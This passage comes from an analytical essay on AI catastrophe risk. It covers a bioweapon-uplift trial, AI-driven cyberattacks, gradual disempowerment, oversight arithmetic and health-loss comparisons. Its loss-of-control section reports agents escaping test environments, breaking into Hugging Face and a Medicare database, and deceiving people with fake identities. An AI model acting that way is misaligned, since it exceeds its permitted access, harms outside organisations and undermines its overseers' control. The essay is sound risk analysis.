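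The finding of "no significant difference" is weak because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. It also didn't require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project.

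The result could mean that a chatbot can't supply hands-on skill, or only that the chatbots of mid-2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out which. In one of the tasks, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, or 41% of those 29.

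Many of the failures thus began with planning, where AI should be most useful. The models often gave wrong advice, and the novices, like the junior programmer who can't check a chatbot's code, lacked the knowledge to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues, at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial offers little reassurance about current systems. But only another trial could show how much these models help, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

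Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a poor defence anyway, since the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial offers some support for this, as more than half the participants without AI learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult without a mentor. But more than 90% of each group failed to complete the central tasks, even though their conditions were much easier than an attacker's would be.

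AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training develop biological weapons, though they had not found that the models could do so. Anthropic has since reported that older models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but it no longer says this about its newer models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The company also revised its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so assessments from before and after the change are hard to compare.

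Safeguards can also lapse. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons questions were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. That figure includes all the unfiltered exchanges, whether or not they were dangerous.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. In one, a scientist was preparing a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, and there were signs that the work was meant for a military research body. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that anyone intended harm. The same research can serve a vaccine or a weapon. In these cases skilled people sought AI's help with dangerous biology, which is a different concern from AI turning novices into experts.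 Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported that as of October 2026 there was no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project on its own or released a pathogen.

### Cyberattacks on systems that people depend on

Criminals already use AI for more than advice. In November 2026 Google reported what it called the first observed case of attackers using AI to find and exploit software weaknesses with no human intervention. Kumari explains in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that the system studied security updates to work out which flaws they had fixed, then wrote attacks on those flaws. Its operators seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

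Such attacks are cheap. HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* (2026) reports that a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites in the autumn of 2026. The agents broke into over 100 of them for about $5,000 in computing costs, or roughly $50 each. The harm to the best-known victims was small. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that the hacker had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said he had reached only a minor page of user manuals.

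The FBI warned on 13 November that criminals had been using another agent, built for security testing, since at least August. The FBI said the tool lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) lists energy and healthcare among the targeted sectors.

It is less clear whether serious damage has increased. Reuters polled 16 technology, insurance and cybersecurity firms, and most saw between 30% and 100% more attacks in October 2026 than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that some had to turn victims away. But Rapid7 counted 41% more attacks without more critical incidents, and Sophos and Huntress saw no rise in cases. These firms sell protection, so they have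 some interest in alarming people, which makes the reports of no increase more informative. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* says that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, many exploiting familiar weaknesses. The main change was that attackers could work faster, more persistently and more cheaply.

A cyberattack can cause physical harm by disrupting things people need, such as medical care and food. In October 2026, an attack on a hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, forced staff to work on paper and send critical patients elsewhere, although the emergency room stayed open, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). An attack like this can harm patients whether or not the attackers use AI. Other attackers have hit supermarket refrigeration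 equipment, and officials partly blame Iran, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026).

To cause mass deaths, attackers would have to disable many hospitals, power stations or water systems at once, defeat the backups, and prevent repairs for days or weeks. Criminals who want a ransom have little reason to do this, though a hostile state in wartime might. Criminals also have not automated their whole business. LB.ua reports that hackers were too busy to deal with one American company that had agreed to pay a ransom, and asked it to wait.

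444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told the Guardian that an AI attack could cause a worldwide blackout or a week-long collapse of the payments system this year or next. He thinks people would recover from such an attack, and he hopes it would bring world leaders to their senses. A long blackout could still kill many people.

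### Loss of control over capable agents

Loss of control requires a system that pursues something its operators don't want, gets past the barriers around it, and resists being stopped. Several companies' agents met the first two of these conditions in 2026. To cause mass harm, a system would also need the means to hurt many people.

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not authorised the break-in and later disclosed it, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*.

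Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had also left their test environment and hacked other systems, and Meta disclosed a similar case in August (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). HuffPost Greece describes an OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare database during an internal evaluation and accessed non-public records. India's cybersecurity agency has said that agents being tested hacked several organisations there and read confidential documents (Report, 2026, *AI agents hack systems of several companies in India*). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code, without anyone prompting it to.

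Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist quoted by Egan, says that the agents were "just trying to complete their goals" and did not know that they were cheating. Nobody can be sure whether the agents "knew" this, but the danger is the same either way.

The companies could still switch off the agents in these incidents, so the companies had not lost control in the strict sense. But barriers they had trusted did not hold, and they learned this from break-ins at real organisations. There is no public case of an agent that has kept itself running for long against its operators' efforts, or gathered enough money and machines to operate without them. People could also lose control by handing it over gradually, without any agent breaking out.

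Yoshua Bengio and Hinton, two of the field's best-known figures, disagree less about how bad this is than the headlines suggest. According to TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’*, Bengio says that humanity is "losing control" of AI, while Hinton says "we're still in control". But Bengio is describing where things are heading, and Hinton also expects smarter systems to have "more ability to escape control".

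Anthropic is more reassuring about its own models. In its *Risk Report*, it argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment here means goals or behaviour that conflict with what the developers want. Anthropic concedes that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in reaching a reassuring conclusion.

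### How likely experts think catastrophe is

In the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, in autumn 2023. They asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. These forecasts are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two questions, but the change of wording probably explains much of the gap, which shows how loosely researchers hold these numbers.

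In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of debate between the groups barely narrowed the gap.

Individual estimates are higher, partly because people who are very worried are more likely to give one. In September 2026 Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Egan puts the chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity at 10% to 20%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine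 Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give a percentage and argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who appeared on a panel with Hinton, objects to both "doomerism" and utopian talk.

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. The 2023 survey included permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and set no deadline in the two questions above. The tournament counted only extinction by 2100. Yudkowsky's claim is conditional, so someone could accept it and still think extinction is unlikely because they expect nobody to build such a system soon.

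Specialists and superforecasters differed eightfold on the same question, and definitions don't explain why. Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to start from. Specialists may see dangers that outsiders miss, or may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, and nobody knows whether that skill carries over to something unprecedented.

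The wet-lab trial is also a reason for caution about expert forecasts. Subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks in the eight-week trial, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. The forecasters overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help. Their error is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of extinction over a century, but theirs is one of the few forecasts about AI's dangers that anyone has been able to check.

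### The sceptical case after the events of 2026

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest sceptical case. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better model has little effect until companies build products around it and organisations learn to use them, which happens most slowly in fields where mistakes kill people. They also think people can control an AI without outthinking it, because institutions can restrict its access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to shut it down. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI speculative, and want policy to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong.

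They add that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because that depends on what the person does with the answer. The best defences are therefore outside the model, such as email filters that stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Anthropic's five biology cases fit this argument well, because even after investigating, the company couldn't say whether the scientists meant harm.

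The events of 2026 weaken two parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Slow adoption is much less reassuring about criminals, who have no regulators to satisfy and lose little when an attack fails. Within months, criminals were using agents that could break into websites for $50 each. The escapes from test environments are a more serious problem, because their case relies on ordinary controls such as confining experimental systems, and three of the richest AI developers failed to do that. Narayanan and Kapoor would no doubt reply that better controls might have prevented the break-ins, but companies racing to release new models have reasons to skimp on them.

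Newer AI models also weaken the sceptics' best experimental evidence on biology, because they avoid some of the planning mistakes that held novices back in 2025. The sceptics are still right that no one has demonstrated the whole process of using a chatbot to make a working weapon.

Other evidence from 2026 supports them. Rapid7 saw attacks rise while critical incidents stayed level, and many of the weaknesses were old ones that organisations could have repaired. Defenders also use AI. In October, researchers used it to find hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, and European governments took some of their sites offline as a precaution. Hinton objects that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. That is true of a single break-in, but a hospital with backups can survive one. The objection is far more worrying for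 a pathogen, because nobody can call it back.

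## How weakened judgement could contribute to catastrophe

A company that lets AI agents write its software still needs people who can read the code and spot a dangerous mistake. If those people lose the skill, or never learn it, cognitive harm becomes a safety problem. Some writers go further and argue that cognitive harm and catastrophe are stages of a single process. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives the starkest version of this argument, in which people who delegate more and more to AI lose their own abilities until they can no longer contest what it does or regain control. The paper concerns future systems far more capable than today's, and it supports this sequence with reasoning rather than data.

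The process has five links. In the table, "observed" means that researchers have measured the link, "inferred" means that it follows from measurements plus a further assumption, and "conjectured" means that it depends on argument or analogy.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| People and organisations delegate tasks to AI | Observed |
| Skills and institutional knowledge fade | Observed for learners, over minutes to weeks; inferred for experts and organisations |
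| People get worse at checking AI's work | Observed in experiments; inferred for workplaces over years |
| Organisations delegate more as a result | Inferred |
| Taking the tasks back becomes too costly | Conjectured |

### How well the links hold

People already delegate work to AI. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote part or all of about 9% of published US news articles. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of them the agent took at most ten steps before someone intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Most of these agents work under close human supervision, so a lot depends on how well people check their work.

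The trials with students and programmers measured what individuals learned. Institutional knowledge is what an organisation's staff collectively know about how its work is done and why, much of it unwritten. A hospital could lose this knowledge without any employee forgetting anything, if staff retire and none of their successors have done the work themselves. This inference is reasonable, but the trials didn't test it.

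There is better evidence that delegation makes people worse at checking. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large consequences. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) collects older research on automation, which found that people pay less attention to whatever a machine is handling and that clinicians follow automated advice even when it is wrong. An expert can make these mistakes on her first day with a new system, long before her skills fade. Poor checking is also easier to fix than lost skill, because an employer can restore attention by rotating reviewers or planting test errors, while a skill may take years to rebuild. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about loss of skill in 1983, arguing that automation makes systems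 harder to oversee partly because the overseers' own abilities decline.

Poor checking can lead to more delegation. Errors nobody catches don't appear in a system's record, so it looks more reliable than it is. A firm whose staff can no longer do a job also cannot hand it back to them. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI may make the world so fast and complicated that relying on more AI looks like the only way to cope. Errors with visible consequences tend to discourage delegation, though. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o once its flattery had become obvious. The loop between poor checking and delegation therefore depends on errors that stay hidden or that harm someone other than the organisation that delegated.

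Nobody has shown that taking tasks back from AI becomes too difficult or expensive. The argument that it does rests mostly on other technologies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes lock-in, in which sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate make a choice hard to reverse. Its example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which Britain settled by law in 1846. But the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, replaced them afterwards. A government or an industry that wants change badly enough can replace an entrenched system, even when doing so is very expensive.

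Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could be hard to remove once it runs power grids, because being able to switch it off would make the grids less reliable, which people may not accept. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, a society that can't run its hospitals without AI is fragile but not permanently disempowered, as long as voters, courts or managers can still change how the AI works.

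### An oversight calculation

A simple calculation shows how better AI and worse checking combine. All the numbers are invented.

missed errors = decisions × AI error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

| | Weaker AI, careful reviewers | Better AI, careless reviewers | Better AI, careless reviewers, more decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
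| Errors made | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors missed | 2 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Missed errors per decision | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The AI makes a fifth as many errors per decision, but the share of decisions with an error that reviewers miss falls only from 2% to 1.6%, because careless checking cancels most of the improvement. Reviewers as careful as the original ones would have cut it to 0.4%. Each decision is still slightly safer than before, so weakened judgement does not necessarily make things worse overall. But the total number of missed errors exceeds the original total once the organisation makes more than 125 decisions for every 100 it used to make, and at 1,000 it is eight times as high.

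Whether the rate or the total matters more depends on the kind of error. If people used to make the 900 extra decisions themselves, and made more mistakes than the AI does, handing those decisions to the AI reduced the harm. This is a fair way to judge ordinary mistakes in invoices or appointments. The total matters more when a single error can't be undone. If one missed error in a thousand started an irreversible disaster (another invented figure), two missed errors would carry a 0.2% chance of disaster, and sixteen would carry 1.6%.

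That last step assumes the errors are independent, and they may not be. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so sixteen missed errors might happen at the same time and overwhelm any backup. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes errors that spread, as when an agent stores a wrong result and reuses it in later steps.

The growth in volume is the best-supported assumption in the example. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck. A company in that position can slow down, hire more reviewers or review less carefully, and competition favours the last option.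 The fall in the catch rate from 80% to 20% has much less support. The experiments show that reviewers miss errors, but not how far a workforce's catch rate drops over several years of using AI.

### A few good reviewers, or AI reviewers

One answer to the calculation is that not everyone needs to be good at checking. Most passengers can't fly a plane, but they are safe because pilots can. A small group of well-trained overseers might be enough for AI too.

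Whether a few experts do better than careless reviewers who look at everything depends on which decisions the experts check. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the experts have time to check only 100 but catch 80% of the errors they see. If they choose at random, they will see about 2 errors and catch 1.6 on average, leaving 18.4, which is worse than the careless reviewers would do. But if someone can pick out the riskiest 100 decisions, and these contain 14 of the errors, the experts will catch 11.2, leaving 8.8. Random checks are still useful because they show how often the AI is wrong and whether it is getting worse.

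A few overseers are enough when someone can tell in advance which decisions are dangerous. An AI system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human attention it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

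A society would also have to replace these overseers as they retired, which means paying novices to do routine work that a machine would do more cheaply. It could afford this for a few critical jobs, and governments can require it, but companies are unlikely to do it voluntarily when the benefit comes decades later and mostly to others.

Another answer is that AI can help people check AI. It can read everything, doesn't get bored, and can point reviewers to the passages that need a second look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for mistakes in American food-benefit payments. In the standard case, the AI flagged 80% of the errors it was capable of detecting, and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors it flagged. The simulation then varied each figure separately. In the version that combined flags with ordinary review, failures by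 the reviewers did more damage than failures by the AI, because a flagged case got no further check, while an unflagged one could still come up for ordinary review. The simulation concerns payment errors rather than errors in AI's own work, but any system that sends its hardest cases to one person has the same weakness.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* gives a second reason for caution. It tested a new display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. That added confidence could even encourage further delegation. Still, these were early designs, and faster checking helps when there is too much to review. AI reviewers that correct errors without a person would not depend on human judgement. They would help most if they made different mistakes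 from the AI they check, which is hard to guarantee when companies train both on similar data.

### Four accounts of how the damage grows

Four accounts connect slow damage to existential catastrophe, and they disagree about how much people's weakened thinking has to do with it.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two hypotheses. In the decisive one, a single superintelligent AI system with global reach causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the accumulative one, many AI systems each cause smaller disruptions in their own part of the economy or politics, and the damage spreads as those parts affect one another. This weakens society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

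Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have polluted public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and distrust from years of disinformation stops governments from restoring order. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The trigger resembles the worldwide blackout that Hinton expects people to recover from, but Kasirzadeh argues that recovery depends on the state of society when the power fails. Her scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how the harms could combine but gives no reason to think that they will.

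Gradual disempowerment could happen without a triggering event. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that steady improvements in AI could end human influence even if no system sought power. This could happen because machines would become more competitive than people in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation, and as they need it less, people become less able to steer them. In politics, according to Jedlička's summary, the result would be an effective state run by AI in which citizens have no real say.

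In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people could be as clever and well informed as ever but lose influence because nobody needs their labour or consent, much as skilled weavers lost out to the power loom. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* charts this scenario as a path from capable AI, through lost jobs, to people who can't afford to live, and loss of skill isn't one of the steps. Evidence on whether chatbots weaken reasoning can therefore do little to strengthen the case for gradual disempowerment and can't refute it.

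The two threats could still interact. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the analysis of conversations with Claude, suggests that before people compete with AI agents, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If the people in those teams mostly pass on what the AI produces, and the teams win because they are cheaper or faster, then important work will reflect human values less and less, even though a person approves all of it. This is a conjecture, and the severe cases in the study were rare.

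Enfeeblement, as described in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview, is the version of catastrophe that makes cognitive harm central. Competition pushes companies to replace their staff with AI, and people hand over more and more functions to it because it is convenient. Once AI does nearly all the intellectual work, and eventually the physical work, people have little reason to learn anything. They forget how their civilisation works and depend on AI completely, like the humans in the film *WALL-E*. But the loss of skill comes late in this story, after AI can already do the jobs, so it helps to explain why people could not take control back, but not why they gave it up.

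The same overview includes a story about automated warfare in which nobody's judgement weakens. Military leaders know that letting AI control retaliation could start a war by accident, and would prefer that no country did it. They do it anyway because they fear an enemy that reacts faster. One system falsely detects an attack and retaliates, other systems respond, and the war is over before people have worked out how it began. Better-educated generals would face the same pressure, which only an agreement between rival countries could remove.

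Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the most modest claim. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not destroy humanity's future itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one. War between great powers is the usual example, since it might lead countries to build or use weapons of mass destruction. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already in use in 2022 was such a factor because recommendation systems spread falsehoods and polarised voters, surveillance tools strengthened repressive governments, and rivalry over AI raised tension between nuclear powers.

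This account can be right even without superintelligence, permanent dependence on AI, or any decline in people's skills. But it includes no estimate of how large the effect is. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose not to weigh AI's benefits, though they accept that AI could help people deal with existential risks. They make a plausible case that AI worsens some dangers, but they don't show that it increases the total risk.

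The futurist Roger Spitz (2026) offers a more popular version of the same worry. He asks whether "superstupidity", which includes trusting algorithms in place of one's own understanding, could be as dangerous as superintelligence. He also calls limiting human choice an existential risk in itself, though a strict definition of existential risk would require the loss of choice to be drastic and permanent.

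### Whether people would let it happen

A major weakness of the gradual scenarios is that hardly anyone in them objects. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks why politicians couldn't win elections by promising to stop spending on machines while people starve, and how the shareholders would have lost their money in the first place. Jedlička makes the criticism more systematic, arguing that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit both describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People have resisted threatening technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and American screenwriters campaigned in 2023 for rules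 on its use. Jedlička adds that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, so a uniform, worldwide loss of control is less likely than several different outcomes.

The machine-breakers lost, and machines took over the work. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt, which would make resistance harder than it was for the weavers. He himself expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc in its defence. He doesn't think resistance makes the future safe, and he predicts conflict, possibly violent, some of it provoked by the mere expectation of very powerful AI. His argument gives good reason to doubt that people will slide smoothly into dependence, but only weak reason to expect a good result.

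A more technical criticism is that nothing could prove the accumulative account wrong. Kasirzadeh says that harms build up until they cross a critical threshold, but she leaves its value to other research. Without a value, a defender of the account can count a bad year as accumulation and a good year as one of the temporary recoveries she allows for. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists finding thresholds as an open research problem in gradual disempowerment, and warns that people might not notice they were giving up control until they had already done so.

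Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction, and replies that societies really are complex. She proposes monitoring for early warnings and simulating how harms combine. Until someone does this research, nobody can say how close any society is to collapse. The decisive hypothesis has a similar problem, since nobody can test what a superintelligence would do before one exists. The accumulative accounts are easier to test because they make claims about the next few years.

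| Account | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk | Societies that use more AI recover from blackouts, crashes and attacks as quickly as before |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments and companies go on serving groups whose work they no longer need |
| Enfeeblement | Organisations keep enough skill to run essential services without AI, and regularly prove it |
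| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's risk factor | Places with more AI-driven misinformation respond to outbreaks as well as other places do |

Pensioners are some evidence against gradual disempowerment. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, so people can keep influence after employers stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote and that workers' taxes pay for the pensions. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend on whoever owned the AI, and votes might not be enough to preserve people's influence.

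### Sudden disasters and what the public believes

Many catastrophes could happen without any weakening of human judgement. An engineered pathogen could kill millions even if everybody's skills were intact, so preventing deskilling would do little to stop a terrorist. The companies whose agents broke into outside organisations in 2026 employ some of the world's best programmers. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls gradual disempowerment a "Phase 2" problem, one that people will face only if they first manage to align AI with human wishes and prevent catastrophic misuse. It also warns that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

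Weakened public knowledge matters more once a sudden disaster has begun. Epistemic security is a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable information, particularly under pressure. In an outbreak, doctors have to recognise and report an unusual illness, officials have to announce it, and people have to believe the announcement and act on it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that quarantine, masks and mass vaccination all depend on public trust, and that misinformation and anti-vaccine conspiracy theories spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. They make a similar argument about climate change, where the public and politicians have to agree on the danger before they can agree on a response. Distrust would make a pandemic deadlier whether or not AI had any part in causing it.

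AI can damage trust without persuading anyone. Once convincing fakes are common, people can dismiss real evidence as fake, an effect that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call the "liar's dividend". Kasirzadeh describes a similar problem in private life, where a message that seems to come from a relative may be fake. This distrust would make it hard for a health agency to trace contacts by telephone, because people would have good reason to hang up.

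Public resistance during COVID-19 shows that distrust can hinder the response to a pandemic. It doesn't show how much of that distrust AI caused, and people refused vaccines long before recommendation algorithms existed. Chatbots could still make an outbreak worse, because although most of their effect on opinions fades within months, an outbreak can grow out of control in weeks.

Marchal and colleagues worry about a slower change, in which AI agents act as journalists, archivists and scientists and people stop reviewing the agents' work. They warn of "epistemic drift" and propose ways to trace where information came from, as well as "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. For emergencies, tracing is more urgent than the sanctuaries, because officials who can prove that a warning is theirs are more likely to be believed.

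Chatbots could also help. During an outbreak, a health agency could use them to offer millions of people the kind of conversation that reduced belief in conspiracy theories in experiments by Costello and colleagues. The agency would depend on the few companies that run the most popular chatbots, and on people continuing to trust them. If one of those chatbots gave wrong advice about a new disease, the advice would reach all those people before doctors had time to learn that it was wrong.

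## How to weigh a common small harm against an uncertain very large one

A government that takes both concerns seriously has to divide its money between them. It may have to choose between teaching children to reason without a chatbot and watching for engineered viruses, which means comparing a mild loss that may affect a great many people with a disaster that may never come. The usual method is to estimate, for each harm, how many people it affects, how much each person loses, how long the loss lasts, how probable the harm is, whether people can undo it, and how much of it a given effort would prevent.

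### A unit that covers both harms

Epidemiologists compare deaths with mild illnesses by counting lost years of health. One disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is the loss of one year of full health. The measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the healthy years they lose while living with an illness or disability (Our World in Data, 2026). A person can lose one DALY by dying a year early or by losing a tenth of her health for ten years.

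The years lost to death are the number of deaths multiplied by the years those people would otherwise have lived. For illness, researchers multiply the number of people with a condition by its disability weight, as *The Burden of Mental Disorders in the Eastern Mediterranean Region, 1990-2013* describes. The weight runs from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (equivalent to death). Health professionals once made the judgements behind the weights, but since 2010 members of the public have made them. They read short descriptions of two people and say which one is healthier, according to *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*.

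Cognitive harm from AI has no official disability weight, so any figure for it is a guess, but existing weights give a sense of scale. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, a survey in four European countries, gives mild hearing impairment a weight of 0.011. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* gives mild neck pain 0.055. By these weights, a 1% loss of health is about as bad as mild hearing impairment, and a 5% loss is about as bad as mild neck pain.

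### A worked example

Suppose that ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users each lose 1% of a healthy life-year annually for ten years, and that a catastrophe would kill one billion people who each had 40 years left. All these inputs are invented except the number of users. Nobody has converted the results of the trials on learning into lost health.

cognitive loss = 1.2 billion × 0.01 × 10 = 120 million healthy life-years

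loss if the catastrophe happens = 1 billion × 40 = 40 billion healthy life-years

break-even probability = 120 million ÷ 40 billion = 0.3%

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its size multiplied by its probability. At 0.3% the catastrophe's expected loss equals the cognitive loss, and at any higher probability it is greater. The break-even probability changes a great deal with the assumptions:

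| Assumption changed | Cognitive loss | Loss if the catastrophe happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 million | 40 billion | 0.3% |
| Each user loses 5% a year | 600 million | 40 billion | 1.5% |
| Only one user in ten loses anything | 12 million | 40 billion | 0.03% |
| The loss lasts 40 years | 480 million | 40 billion | 1.2% |
| The catastrophe kills all 8 billion people | 120 million | 320 billion | 0.04% |
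| The catastrophe kills one million people | 120 million | 40 million | None, since the cognitive loss is larger even if the catastrophe is certain |

To use a break-even figure, we only need to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below it, not the exact probability. Here, the forecasts fall on both sides. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. At least one of the tournaments counted only events that killed 800 million people or more, and the forecasts cover about half of the ten years in the example.

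In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to judge how severe 24 risks would be over the next five years. Their top severity level began at one million deaths or $100 billion in losses. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th. But the 120 million healthy life-years lost in the last row of the table are equivalent to three million deaths, counting 40 lost years per death, so if the example were right, cognitive harm would belong at the top level.

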